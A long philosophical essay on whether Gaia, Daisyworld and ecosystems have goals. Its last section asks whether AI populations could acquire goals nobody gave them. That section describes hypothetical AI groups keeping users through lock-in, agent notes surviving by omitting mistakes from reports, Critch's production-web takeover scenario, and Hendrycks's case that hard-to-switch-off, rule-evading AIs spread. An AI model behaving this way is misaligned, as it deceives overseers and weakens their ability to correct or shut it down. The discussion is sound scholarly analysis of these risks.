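Rocks on a beach are a difficult case for the view that selection can give things functions without reproduction. Waves grind the rocks together, and the hard ones outlast the soft ones. On this view, selection seems to have favoured hardness, which would make hardness a function of the rocks. The philosopher Justin Garson wants to allow selection without reproduction but deny that the rocks have functions. According to Babcock, he argues that rocks interact too little to form a population, so selection can't act on them. Bourrat objects that drought can select between two plants at the edge of a desert, an example from Darwin, even if they never compete or interact. Garson has replied that if we stretch the meaning of "function" far enough, we are no longer discussing the same thing.

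Babcock again accepts the result. He thinks the waves may even produce variety by sorting hard and soft rocks to different levels of the beach, where rocks of each kind wear against one another. He also argues that the Earth's minerals have evolved through differential persistence and growth, and that their features can have functions to a degree. This dispute matters for Gaia because Doolittle's defence of it also relies on selection without reproduction. Anyone who says that a durable biosphere's feedbacks have functions has to either accept that a durable pebble's hardness has one too or explain the difference.

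On the organisational account, whether a system has a goal depends on how it works now, not on its ancestry. Fulda describes the account's central idea, "closure of constraints", as a network of parts that depend on one another and together produce and maintain the whole. In a living cell, for example, the membrane holds in the chemicals that the cell uses to make more membrane. Such a system depends on its own activity and would fall apart if it stopped. Fulda contrasts this with thermostats and guided missiles, whose goals come from their designers. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea to particular actions. They treat an animal's goals as temporary states that its perception and movement tend towards, linked as means and ends to its self-maintenance.

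A candle flame is a problem for this account, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, whose version Babcock discusses, reply that flames, hurricanes and the water cycle form simple cycles that depend mostly on outside conditions. They concede that any goals such things had would be radically different from an organism's. García-Valdecasas (2021) argues in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that autocatalysis, a chemical reaction whose products speed it up, fits the definition of a self-producing system but has no goal. Garson objects that a panic disorder helps to keep itself going, so on this account it would seem to have a function.

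Daisyworld falls just short of the organisational standard. When the star's brightness is 1.2, a black daisy on a bare planet would be at about 46°C, too hot to grow, so black daisies need white ones to cool the planet. White daisies can survive at that brightness without black ones. When the brightness is 0.8, a white daisy on a bare planet would be at about 6°C and would die faster than it could seed, so white daisies need black ones to warm the planet, but black daisies can survive without white ones. At either brightness, only one species depends on the other to survive.

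### Many parts with one purpose

Evolutionary biologists often describe an animal as if it were an agent with a goal. They might say that a honeybee eats other workers' eggs because it wants the queen's offspring to survive. Okasha says the bee doesn't literally want anything, but that the description is useful if the animal has what he calls unity of purpose. This means that its different traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, usually its own survival and reproduction.

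The condition can fail in real organisms. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome that stops them from making sperm with a Y chromosome. These males have far fewer working sperm, which harms the fly but benefits that X chromosome. An ant infected with liver flukes climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The flukes need to get inside a sheep. Okasha says a biologist who treated either animal as a fully unified agent would not understand what it was doing. Most organisms are unified only because they suppress internal conflict, for example by shuffling genes fairly into eggs and sperm.

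Daisyworld lacks this unity because each daisy's colour spreads for that daisy's own benefit, so nothing stops a plant like kudzu from ruining the climate for the rest. The daisies' opposing effects on temperature don't by themselves rule out unity. The hormones that steady blood sugar also have opposing effects, but they evolved for the good of one animal.

Groups could still have goals of their own, and Levin has suggested a way to compare them with individuals. He treats agency as a matter of degree, from single cells to collectives, and measures it by the size of the states a system works to reach. A cell that keeps its salt content steady works towards a state no bigger than itself, while the cells of an injured flatworm together rebuild an entire body. On this view, a group can have larger goals than its members.

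The measure is attractive for Gaia, but it only measures the size of a goal, so we need another way to show that there is one. Daisyworld's steady climate covers a planet, which would give its daisies a larger goal than any animal's, but only if they are working towards a steady climate rather than spreading wherever they grow well and steadying it by accident.

### Four cases compared

The table applies each account to the same four systems. The verdicts on Daisyworld follow from the definitions and the model's equations.

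| Account | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat | Swimming bacterium | Daisyworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Yes, unless Nagel's extra condition excludes it | Yes | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| Negative feedback | Only if the pull of gravity counts as feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inner representation | No | Arguably, in its setting | Unclear | No |
| Field theory | Barely | Yes | Yes | A patch of daisies, yes; the planet, unclear |
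| Selected effects | No | Only through its designer's choices | Yes | Each daisy's colour has a function, but the steady climate has none |
| Organisational | No | No, its goal is its designer's | Yes | Not quite |
| Unity of purpose | No | No | Yes, if its genes share an interest | No |
| Size of the goal, if there is one | A point in the bowl | One room's temperature | Food around one cell | A planet's climate |

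Daisyworld's plasticity is limited, so it passes the behavioural test only under some conditions. Under a bright enough star, the planet's final state depends on its initial state. It is unclear whether Daisyworld is goal-directed under field theory. The climate surrounds and guides each small patch of daisies, but only starlight surrounds the planet as a whole, and starlight carries no information about which temperature suits daisies.

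Everyone can agree that a bacterium has a goal, apart from doubts about whether it represents anything. Disagreement starts with the thermostat, which meets the behavioural test as well as any organism but gets its goal from someone else. The accounts differ sharply over Daisyworld. It passes the tests of behaviour and feedback but fails those that require its stability to exist for the sake of the whole, whether because selection favoured that stability, because the parts maintain one another, or because the parts share an interest.

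People may also see goals that aren't there. Okasha cites experiments suggesting that humans tend to do this from a young age. He gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which seem to plan detours around obstacles to reach their prey. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. He suspects that thermostats, tadpoles and migrating birds may have nothing in common except that they all remind people of someone pursuing an aim. A biologist learns nothing about how a salmon finds its stream by studying how a salamander regrows a leg. In his view, goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world only if such systems share something in their internal workings, and the best candidate is an inner representation of the goal.

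Fulda is more optimistic, but thinks an account of agency has to show that goals explain something a list of causes would miss. Cheetahs and amoebas hunt by completely different mechanisms, yet knowing that each is trying to catch its prey lets us predict how it will respond when the prey turns. Daisyworld does poorly by this standard. Someone who knew only that the planet aims at a mild climate would correctly predict that white daisies spread when the star brightens. But they would have no reason to expect the sudden collapse under a very bright star or the planet's death after kudzu arrives, both of which the equations predict.

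## Are ecosystems goal-directed wholes?

Before Lovelock raised the question about the planet, ecologists had argued for half a century about whether a living community is a whole with goals of its own. Forests and ponds are easier to study than planets, because there are many of them and biologists can recreate small ones in a laboratory.

### The forest as an organism

After fire or logging clears a forest, different plants take over the ground in turn, often until a forest grows back. Ecologists call this succession. Clements (1916), in *Plant succession*, compared its stages to an organism's development, drawing on his observations of vegetation in Nebraska and the western United States. The adult corresponds to the "climax", the lasting vegetation that a region's climate favours.

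A climax forest seems to pass both of Nagel's behavioural tests for a goal. The first is that it returns after a disturbance. *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (Gleason 1926) describes how loggers cut a beech and maple forest in northern Michigan and brush fires then swept the clearing. Fireweed, raspberries and elder grew up first, but within a few years young beeches and maples had overtopped them. The climax also has plasticity, since the same kind of forest can develop on bare rock or in a lake that fills with sediment. *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms* (Tansley 1935) counts this against the comparison with an organism, because no animal or plant reaches the same adult form from opposite beginnings. But a homing torpedo can reach the same target from opposite starting points, and Nagel would have taken that as a sign of a goal.

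### "Merely a coincidence"

Henry Gleason, a botanist at the New York Botanical Garden, thought Clements had misread what he saw. In Gleason's account, every plant scatters seeds, most of which land nearby and a few far away. A seed grows wherever the light, water and soil suit it, and its neighbours affect it only by changing those conditions. The vegetation of a place therefore depends on which seeds happen to arrive and which of them can survive there.

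He illustrated the role of chance with pools that farmers might dig far from any natural pond. The wind brings cattail seeds to some, and birds carry other water plants to the rest. After three or four years, one pool is full of cattails, another of bulrushes and a third of irises, although conditions are the same in all three. As the pools silt up, one may become a willow thicket, and another, which no shrub seeds reach, may become a small meadow. If succession worked like an organism's growth, the pools should go through the same stages and end up alike.

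Plant communities also lack the clear edges of organisms. Along the Mississippi floodplain, the forest in one mile looks just like the forest in the next, but species gradually drop out and others appear, and after several hundred miles the flora has almost completely changed. Nobody would call the forests at the two ends the same community, yet no boundary separates them. Gleason concluded that a plant community is "scarcely even a vegetational unit, but merely a coincidence".

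According to *H.A. Gleason and the Individualistic Hypothesis Revisited* (2002), people have commonly misread Gleason as saying that communities are random collections of species. He accepted that plants change the conditions around them, for example by shading the ground and adding humus to sand, and that these changes affect which species survive. So his evidence counts against communities having fixed membership, boundaries or order of development, but it has less bearing on whether the species that end up together regulate anything.

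### Tansley's ecosystem

Arthur Tansley, an Oxford botanist, admired Clements but objected to how the ecologist John Phillips used Clements's ideas in the 1930s. Phillips's articles reminded him of "the exposition of a creed". Phillips held that succession can only go forwards, as growth does. Tansley replied that vegetation can also go gradually backwards. Persistent grazing can turn forest into grassland, and he thought it extremely probable that rain could turn forest into heath by washing nutrients out of the soil. He also saw no reason to insist on one climax for each climate, since regular fires or mowing can keep vegetation in a quite different lasting state.

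Phillips also believed that a community as a whole acts as a cause, because its properties differ from the sum of what its members would do separately. Tansley thought this sum was meaningless, because organisms always act under some conditions, and in a community those conditions include the other members. To him, the activity of the whole was just the combined activity of organisms that affect one another. He accepted that new entities arise in this way, but he thought someone who completely understood hydrogen and oxygen could predict the properties of water.

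Tansley was willing to call a mature plant community a "quasi-organism", much as people do with human societies, because its parts have adjusted to one another. But he thought the basic unit of nature should include the soil, the climate and everything else that acts on the organisms. He called this unit an ecosystem and regarded it as a system in the physicist's sense, like an atom or the solar system.

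Tansley also proposed an explanation for why ecosystems tend to be stable. Systems are always forming, and those whose parts fail to adjust to one another break up, so there is "a kind of natural selection of incipient systems". This is selection by survival, which Doolittle applied to planets nearly eighty years later. But Tansley meant it to cover everything that lasts, including atoms. The atoms of light elements are far more stable than any forest, which other species can invade and whose own components keep changing. An atom is stable without having a goal of lasting, so an ecosystem's stability doesn't show that the ecosystem has such a goal.

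### Do ecosystems have a control system?

By the 1970s many ecologists described ecosystems as cybernetic systems that regulate themselves by feedback. Engelberg and Boyarsky objected in 1979 that such regulation requires a network of signals that joins the parts into a whole, and that ecosystems have no such network. In a body, a tiny amount of a hormone can change what distant organs do, and the organs themselves supply the energy for the response. When wolves eat deer, by contrast, the deer affect the wolves by being food for them, and no separate signal makes the wolves multiply.

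Bernard Patten and Eugene Odum replied in 1981 that ecosystems carry information alongside their flows of matter and energy, and that their control is spread among the parts. On their view, an ecosystem needs no central controller and no fixed setting like a thermostat's. This fairly describes how many ecosystems stay within limits, but it lowers the standard considerably, since Daisyworld also has decentralised control, and so does a lifeless planet whose rocks remove more carbon dioxide when it warms. Their reply therefore defends the claim that ecosystems regulate themselves but leaves open whether the regulation has any purpose.

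### Cahen's argument from by-products

In 1988 the philosopher Harley Cahen took up the question because of its consequences for ethics. Some environmental ethicists had argued that even plants deserve moral consideration. A plant feels nothing, but it tenaciously pursues goals of its own, so things can go well or badly for it. If ecosystems also have goals, people might owe it to them to protect their interests. Cahen's argument against this has three steps:

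1. Only genuine goals can give a system interests. By-products of what its parts do cannot.
2. An ecosystem's apparent goals, such as stability, are by-products unless natural selection has acted on whole communities.
3. According to mainstream theory, selection acts on individuals and not on communities.

The Michigan forest illustrates the second step. Fireweed grows in the clearing because there is light, and the beeches and maples later grow above it. Each plant does what helped its ancestors to reproduce, and their combined behaviour restores the forest. Attributing a goal to the forest would add nothing to this explanation.

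Defenders of the organisational account, which doesn't require a history of selection, will reject the second step. The third step is an empirical claim and could be false. Cahen's conclusion is therefore conditional. If selection among communities were common, an ecosystem's stability could be a goal in the same sense as a mammal's steady temperature.

### Breeding whole ecosystems

Communities can respond to artificial selection. In experiments published in 2000, William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias grew thale cress, a small plant, in pots of sterilised soil to which they had added a little live soil. For 16 generations, they started each new set of pots in one line with soil from the pots whose plants weighed most above ground, and in a second line with soil from the pots whose plants weighed least. In another experiment, they bred communities of pond microbes for high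 or low acidity. The high and low lines diverged in both experiments.

The experimenters were selecting soil communities, each containing thousands of species and millions of individuals. The two lines differed only in which pots the experimenters chose, so the microbes' adaptation to life in pots can't explain why the lines diverged. Some trait of the pots that affected plant growth passed from parent pots to their offspring. Whole ecosystems can therefore meet all three conditions in Lewontin's recipe.

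Later experiments have repeated the result with other traits. In 2015 Kevin Panke-Buisse and colleagues bred soil microbes for their effect on when thale cress flowers, and after ten generations the microbes made plants flower earlier or later. The same year, Manuel Blouin and colleagues selected microbial communities for low carbon dioxide emissions over 21 generations. They estimated that 52% of the variation in emissions was heritable, but both the variation and its heritability shrank over the generations, so selection had less to act on.

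These experiments show that an ecosystem isn't too complicated to be a unit of selection. They are much weaker evidence that nature selects ecosystems, because the experimenters supplied most of the conditions for selection that are usually missing in nature. The pots kept the communities apart. Each new pot got its microbes from a few chosen parents, which avoids the problem of too many parents that a regrown forest has. The experimenters also decided how long a generation lasted and discarded the unsuccessful pots. In a field, microbes move between patches of soil, and new patches don't start from samples of the whole community in a patch that suits plants.

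Meynell and Lopez cite work by Chris Jones and colleagues on "ecological scaffolds", arrangements of the natural environment that may reduce the advantage of cheats within a group. If such arrangements are common, selection among groups of microbes could also be common. But the groups would have to be small and short-lived, like the virus populations in individual rabbits.

The experiments also show that selection for a community-level trait need not benefit the community. Soil in the low line increasingly stunted plants because the experimenters selected it for that effect. Even if natural selection did act on whole ecosystems, we couldn't assume that it favored stability, diversity or any other trait people associate with a healthy ecosystem.

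### What could an ecosystem fail at?

A heart that stops pumping has failed, because pumping is what a heart is supposed to do. If an ecosystem has a goal, it too should be able to fail by some standard of its own. Ecologists often say that parts of an ecosystem, such as the decomposers in a forest, have functions, but philosophers disagree about what this means. *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function* (Clark 2025) compares four theories. One, the selected-effects account, is hard to apply to ecosystems because selection usually favours traits for what they do for organisms rather than ecosystems. The other three don't require selection.

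Tansley described how grazing animals can turn a forest into grassland. They eat young trees, while grasses survive grazing and spread. The grassland lasts as long as the grazing does. The example is a useful test because we can ask whether each theory implies that anything failed.

In *Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, Odenbaugh (2019) defends the systemic capacity account of function and argues that its rivals face serious problems in ecosystem ecology. On this account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to something the whole system can do. According to Clark, detritivores, which eat dead leaves and produce soil, have the function of stabilising nutrient cycling. Lightning and volcanoes can have functions too, because they help turn nitrogen into forms that organisms can use.

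The theory describes well how ecologists work, but it provides no standard by which the whole could fail. When a forest becomes grassland, it loses the capacity to store carbon in wood and gains a capacity to feed grazing animals. Which of these matters depends on what the ecologist is studying. *Can Ecosystems Malfunction?*, a post by jdrakephd about an *Aeon* essay, accepts this. If people set aside a wetland to filter water and it stops filtering, that is a real malfunction, but only because people gave it that job. On this view, anyone who says an ecosystem has broken down has to say whose purposes it no longer serves.

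Antoine Dussault and Frédéric Bouchard attribute functions to the parts of an ecosystem that help it persist. They use the idea of resilience, an ecosystem's ability to stay in a recognisable state, such as coral reef or pine forest, despite disturbances. Clark explains that several species may perform the same function under different conditions. For example, if a drought kills one species of grazer, another that tolerates drought can keep eating the same plants.

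The ecosystem can now fail, because the forest did not persist as a forest. But the grazing animals that destroyed the forest also keep trees out of the grassland, so on this account they have a function there. Every lasting state has parts that help it last, including a dead-looking lake full of algae or a reef overgrown with seaweed. We can use the theory to tell when one state gives way to another, but not to show that the ecosystem was aiming at the first.

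In 2014, Nei Nunes-Neto and colleagues applied the organisational account of goals to ecology, proposing that an ecosystem can be an organisation whose parts keep one another going. Plants turn carbon dioxide into leaves and wood, animals eat the plants, and decomposers break down the remains of both and release nutrients that the plants need. Each group limits where carbon and nutrients can go next and depends on what another group does. Their main example was a bromeliad, a tropical plant that holds a pool of water between its leaves, together with the spiders, flies and other organisms that live on it.

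Failure is easiest to define on this account. If the decomposers died, nutrients would stay in dead leaves, the plants would starve, and the loop would stop. The standard for failure comes from the system itself, since its parts can't continue to exist unless the loop works. Lifeless things can also have functions on this account. Where plants have evolved to survive fire and to control how easily the vegetation burns, fire helps them regrow and can become part of the loop.

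But it is often hard to say where one ecosystem's loop ends. Critics argue that only small, enclosed systems such as the bromeliad qualify, because species move in and out of most ecosystems. Defenders reply that a loop needn't contain everything that affects it and that ecosystems can be closed to different degrees. They suggest looking for clusters of species that interact mostly with one another. In 2007 Jens Olesen and colleagues analysed 51 networks of plants and pollinators, with almost 10,000 species and 20,000 links in total. They found significant clusters in 29 networks, where on average 60% of the links were within a cluster. That makes self-maintaining groups more plausible in large ecosystems, but a record of which insects visit which flowers doesn't show that either would disappear without the other.

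The forest that grazing turned into grassland is also difficult for this account. The grassland has a tight loop, since the grazers need the grass and the grass needs the grazers to keep trees from shading it out. But it is unclear whether one ecosystem died and another replaced it, which would be a failure, or a single ecosystem changed its members, which may be only an adjustment. We can usually tell whether an animal has died or merely changed because it has a body with a skin and a continuous life. Gleason's observations suggest that ecosystems often have nothing equivalent.

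Clark thinks that philosophers worry too much about such cases. He imagines an island with three interacting species and a fourth that occasionally visits from a neighbouring island. Under any of the four theories, deciding whether the visitor has a function in the island's ecosystem requires an arbitrary choice, yet each theory helps explain the visit. He concludes that we should judge a theory by whether it improves our understanding, not by whether it neatly separates functions from everything else. That is reasonable advice for ecologists who want to explain what species do, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the ecosystem itself has a goal, because an answer that changes with the ecologist's interests isn't a fact about the ecosystem.

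### The Earth as an organism

The boundary problem might seem to disappear at the scale of the planet, which has an obvious edge. Meynell and Lopez argue that the Earth can be an organism without being a Darwinian individual, using a definition of an organism from Godfrey-Smith and the philosopher Subrena Smith. On this definition, an organism has different parts that depend on one another and work together to maintain its structure, while matter passes through it and it draws energy from outside. Its parts cooperate a lot and conflict little. An organism can meet these conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and none of them requires rivals or offspring.

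Meynell and Lopez's main comparison is with the holobiont, a host together with the microbes that live in and on it. Humans depend on their gut microbes for good health, but they pick them up from many sources, and a child's microbes need not descend from its parents'. The combination of human and microbes therefore doesn't reproduce as a unit, although it works as one. Gut species also vary greatly from person to person while doing much the same jobs. They see the same pattern in the nitrogen cycle, which continues as the microbes that carry it out change.

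They add that the Earth can have functions in the capacity account's sense, and that this is the right sense of "function" for the Gaia hypothesis. They also suggest that biologists could see the history of life as the Earth's development, like that of a growing organism, and that the Earth has benefited most from evolution because it has outlasted every species on it.

The comparison with the holobiont has a serious gap, because the Earth has no equivalent of the human host. Humans descend from a long line of hosts, and selection among those hosts favoured bodies that could house useful microbes. Selection on at least one of the partners as a whole can therefore help explain why gut and microbes fit together so well. But the Earth's air and rocks have no ancestors that did better or worse at housing life.

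The rise of oxygen, which poisoned many older microbes, also makes it doubtful that the planet has enough cooperation and little enough conflict to be an organism. Meynell and Lopez acknowledge a related worry that the Earth may lack controls that regulate its other controls, which some researchers think an organism needs. They reply that plants and fungi are also loosely integrated, and that being an organism is a matter of degree. On this view, the Earth is still an organism to some degree, though possibly a very low one.

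The idea that the planet develops like an organism repeats Clements's comparison on a larger scale, but without the evidence that made his attractive. Clements could watch many clearings turn back into forest. Biologists have likewise seen enough oaks to know how an oak normally grows and to recognise a stunted one. There is only one Earth to study, so nobody can tell which events in its history were development and which were accidents.

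The capacity account of function also has a drawback. It would let Lovelock and Margulis say that methane has the function of helping to maintain oxygen, but only in the sense in which lightning has the function of fixing nitrogen. That sense is too weak to support the claim that the atmosphere is regulated "for" the biosphere. Meynell and Lopez say it remains to be seen whether their clarification is merely semantic. They hope that thinking of the Earth as an organism will lead researchers to ask better questions, for example about how climate engineering might disrupt other planetary systems. But an Earth system scientist could ask those questions without deciding whether the planet is an organism.

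### Could a planet think?

Some researchers go further and attribute something like cognition to the planet. In 2020 Sergio Rubin, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues expressed the Gaia hypothesis in terms of a mathematical theory that Friston developed to explain the brain. The theory divides the world into a system's inside, its outside, and a boundary between them called a Markov blanket. The inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary, so someone who knew the exact state of the boundary would learn nothing more about the inside by looking outside.

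In Rubin and colleagues' model, the inside is the rate at which living things use energy, and the outside is the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. The boundary has two parts. Changes in global temperature, which the oceans help to drive, play the role of the senses, and changes in greenhouse gases and reflectivity play the role of actions. Over time, the activity of life comes to reflect the amount of sunlight, and life's effects on the air help to keep the climate in its usual range. Rubin and colleagues describe this as the biosphere inferring the state of the outside and acting on what it infers.

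It is unclear what the word "inferring" adds. Sunlight also affects the inside of a stone through its surface, and the temperature inside reflects how sunny the day has been, so someone could use the same language and say that the stone estimates the sunshine. The important question for the Gaia hypothesis is whether life's response steadies the climate, which depends on the feedbacks, however they are described.

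*Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022), by the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the astrobiologist David Grinspoon and the physicist Sara Walker, defines planetary intelligence as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge on the scale of a whole planet, in a way that becomes part of how the planet works. It distinguishes four stages. In the first, a young biosphere has little effect on its planet. In the second, a mature biosphere, like the Earth's before humans, has strong feedbacks that help to maintain it. Industrial civilisation is at the third stage, because it alters the whole planet without controlling the results. At the fourth, a civilisation would manage its effects so that it and the biosphere could last.

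The first two stages restate the Gaia hypothesis and have the same problems. A microbe's genes may contain something like knowledge of how to use nitrate, because ancestors that used it left more descendants. But no microbe's success depended on responding correctly to the state of the global climate, so it is hard to see how a biosphere without people could have collective knowledge of the planet. The fourth stage avoids this problem because people can measure the climate and decide to keep it within limits. If they succeeded, the Earth would have a goal as a thermostat does, because people had chosen the temperature.

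## Could populations of AI systems acquire goals that nobody gave them?

People could give the Earth a goal by choosing a climate and holding it steady. They already give AI systems goals by training and instructing them. Some of these systems are agents, programs built on a language model that can send messages, run code or spend money, and companies can run many of them together. An AI population is a set of AI systems that act on one another or on a shared environment. Even if people gave each member its goals, the population might come to behave as if it had a further goal that nobody gave to any member, much as Daisyworld holds its temperature steady although no daisy aims to do so.

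### What "without selection" can mean

Someone who says that a goal arose without selection may mean any of three things:

1. Nobody chose the outcome.
2. Nothing was copied more than its rivals.
3. Nothing outlasted its rivals.

Nobody chose eyes, but they were selected in another sense, because animals that saw better left more offspring. In the example of the million planets, nobody chose the outcome and nothing was copied, but the regulating planets outlasted the rest. The steady temperature of a lifeless planet whose rocks remove carbon dioxide involves none of these three kinds of selection. Whether selection occurs also depends on the level. In Watson and Lovelock's model, black and white daisies spread at each other's expense, but no planet outlasts or outbreeds another.

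The Gaia debate offers three routes to stable, goal-like behaviour that don't require anyone to copy successful groups. Natural selection is a fourth route, and none of the four requires anyone to choose the outcome.

| Route | Is anything copied more than its rivals? | Does anything outlast its rivals? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of feedback | No | No | Responses that oppose changes in something the systems share |
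| Sorting by persistence | No | Yes, some groups last longer than others | Many groups that differ in ways that affect how long they last |
| Failure and restart with memory | No | Yes, some states of one group last longer than others | Habits that change, failures that end bad states, and something that carries over |
| Natural selection | Yes | Often | Lewontin's three conditions |

### A steady price that no agent wants

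Suppose AI agents trade computing time, with these invented numbers. Together, the buying agents want 10 units for every dollar the price is below $6, and the selling agents offer 10 units for every dollar it is above $4. The price settles at $5, where both sides trade 10 units. If an outside customer wants 4 more units, the price rises only to $5.20, because the buyers cut back and the sellers offer more. It returns to $5 when the customer leaves. No agent has $5 as a target, and the price would behave the same way if every agent were replaced by another that follows the same rule.

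This is ordinary supply and demand, and it works like the opposing daisies. It can also fail as Daisyworld did when kudzu arrived. In the example, each extra dollar on the price narrows the gap between demand and supply by 20 units. If the market also contained agents that wanted 25 more units for each extra dollar, every rise would widen the gap and push the price up further. Dyke and Weaver's work with random organisms suggests that a mixed population may still find some stable point, but their result depended on organisms that respond much faster than their environment changes. AI agents that share a fast market may not meet that condition.

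A steady price is also a weak example of a goal because, although it passes the behavioural tests, it doesn't exist for the sake of the agents or the market.

### A thousand groups of agents

Sorting by persistence needs even less interaction. Suppose that companies deploy 1,000 groups of AI systems to do office work, and that 10% of the groups have habits that make users keep them. Some might remember each user's preferences, and others might store work in a format that no other system can read. Users retire 1% of these groups each week, and 5% of the rest. After 52 weeks, the expected numbers left are

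100 × 0.99⁵² ≈ 59 groups with the habits, and 900 × 0.95⁵² ≈ 62 groups without them.

The share with the habits has risen from 10% to about 49%, as the formula for the million planets predicts. After two years it is about 89%. Nobody copied a group, no group intended to keep its users, and each user decided only about their own group.

But after two years only about 40 of the 1,000 groups remain. Arthur compares this kind of process to pouring gravel through finer and finer meshes. Only the smallest stones reach the bottom, but the meshes didn't make them small. He doesn't count this process as cumulative selection, because nothing new appears for selection to build on.

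Companies would probably replace the groups they retired, and the result then depends on where the replacements come from:

| What replaces a retired group | Groups with the habits after 52 weeks | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of about 122 | Nearly all of the few that remain |
| A new group, with a 10% chance of the habits | About 234 of 1,000 | About 357 of 1,000 |
| A copy of a randomly chosen surviving group | About 487 of 1,000 | Nearly all 1,000 |

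With fresh replacements, the share stops at about 36%, because users keep bringing in groups without the habits. Copying removes that limit. Sorting can therefore make a habit common, but the habit can take over a population of constant size only through copying.

Hermida and Okasha accept that selection in a population can give a trait a function even if nothing reproduces. On their view, the unreadable format could come to have the function of keeping users, even if a programmer originally chose it to save space. They wouldn't say the same of the Earth's feedbacks, because the Earth isn't part of a population. But having a function isn't the same as having a goal. If users began to avoid unreadable formats, these groups would go on using them, whereas Fulda's cheetah turns when the gazelle turns. The 1,000 groups together don't have the goal of keeping users either.

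### Restarts and Arthur's three conditions

A single group could change in a more organised way if it keeps failing and starting again, like Ashby's homeostat. Suppose a company runs one group of agents that share a file of notes on how to do their work, and an engineer restarts the group whenever it stalls or breaks a rule. If this process meets Arthur's three conditions for cumulative selection, it could build up habits that nobody planned.

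**Variation.** The group's features have to change at random over time. This can't happen if its models, instructions and notes are all fixed, but it happens easily if the agents write their own notes, since language models produce different text on different occasions. When an engineer rewrites the instructions to correct a known fault, the change is not random, and the more of the changes come from engineers, the closer the process is to ordinary design.

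**Differential persistence.** Some states of the group have to last longer than others. Notes that lead to a failure soon bring a restart, while notes that avoid a restart stay in use. Notes could avoid a restart by helping the systems do the work well, or by leading them to leave mistakes out of the report that the engineer reads.

A group of AI systems can build on earlier attempts only if enough of what it learned survives each restart. If the engineer restores a clean copy every time, the group learns nothing. If the notes carry over but change too much, the group loses habits as fast as it gains them. Suppose the group needs 20 habits at the same time. If each independently has a 1% chance of being lost at a restart, all 20 survive about 82% of the time. With a 10% chance, that falls to about 12%. Replacing the underlying model could change many habits at once.

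An AI population can therefore meet all three conditions, perhaps more easily than a planet, whose only memory is the life that survives a collapse. But an engineer can easily undo them by deleting the population's notes. As with a biosphere, each small change must also make the group last longer, or later changes will have nothing to build on.

### Critch's processes without a fixed cast

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that the most important patterns may not belong to any particular system. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to run their course whichever agents carry out the steps. When a group walks to a restaurant, for example, it doesn't matter who walks in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

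His main example is a hypothetical economy in which companies adopt AI software that does managers' work, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, until they form a "production web" that needs no human workers. Their goods are cheap, so few people object. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The web eventually uses up resources that people need to live.

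Critch tells several versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and banks are either bypassed by the companies or automate themselves to keep up. The ending is the same each time, which he attributes to competitive pressure. He calls this pressure a control loop because it removes slow ways of producing things and keeps fast ones. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explained that such outcomes are easier to understand from roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, than from what particular firms do.

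This is very close to Doolittle's view of the nitrogen cycle, in which the process lasts while the organisms carrying it out change, and it raises the same difficulty of deciding what counts as one process. By Nagel's behavioural tests the production web would have a goal, since the economy reaches the same end from different starting points and returns to its course when someone interferes with one company. Critch prefers not to call these processes agents, because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it's worth. Competition could also produce the web without any new kind of cause, as slow companies close and others copy the fast ones.

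The versions of the story don't test whether the process is robust, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way. Doolittle similarly complained that Daisyworld's regulation was "baked in". A reviewer who admired the post objected that it assumes companies will always make the most efficient change, when large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. Another reader thought that the largest risks do come from the goals of individual agents, and that the post distracts from them.

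Competitive pressure can also be real but slow. Suppose companies that take care of people reinvest 95% of their profits, their rivals reinvest 99%, and all earn the same return. By the time the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, the companies that take care of people have grown about 6,900-fold, so they have lost ground but are far from extinct. Critch's story requires a much larger advantage, or one that companies can use to change the rules in their favour.

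### Natural selection among AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet all of Lewontin's conditions. In his account, variation comes from companies, armies and individuals who adapt systems to their own needs. He calls inheritance "retention" and points out that it doesn't require exact copying. A new system resembles an older one if developers reuse the older one's design or training data, or if the new system imitates its behaviour. Systems differ in fitness because people adopt and imitate some more than others.

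Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He compares them to male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to breed again. He gives the example of two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other built so tightly into daily operations that switching it off would be very inconvenient. The second is more likely to persist. He also expects companies under pressure to weaken their systems' constraints, for example from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law".

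The conditions seem easy to meet, but meeting them doesn't show which traits will spread. In Bourrat's version of the recipe, the direction of change depends on *β*, the slope that relates a trait to fitness. For AI systems, people largely determine that slope by what they buy, keep and copy. Hendrycks acknowledges that usefulness will spread too, so his argument depends on how often a harmful trait helps a system spread while the people in charge fail to notice or don't care.

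The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this objection in *The Selfish Machine* by comparing AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. An essay on the same theme in Human Progress defines domestication as human control over an animal's reproduction. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by not letting aggressive ones breed, and an animal that escapes this control becomes feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be very dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

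The comparison with dog breeding is a good reply to the claim that evolution must make AI systems selfish. But a breeder can easily see that a dog bites, while a user may not notice that a system has left something out of its report. Breeders also get any traits that come with the one they select, as the soil experiments showed when selection for small plants produced soil that stunted plant growth.

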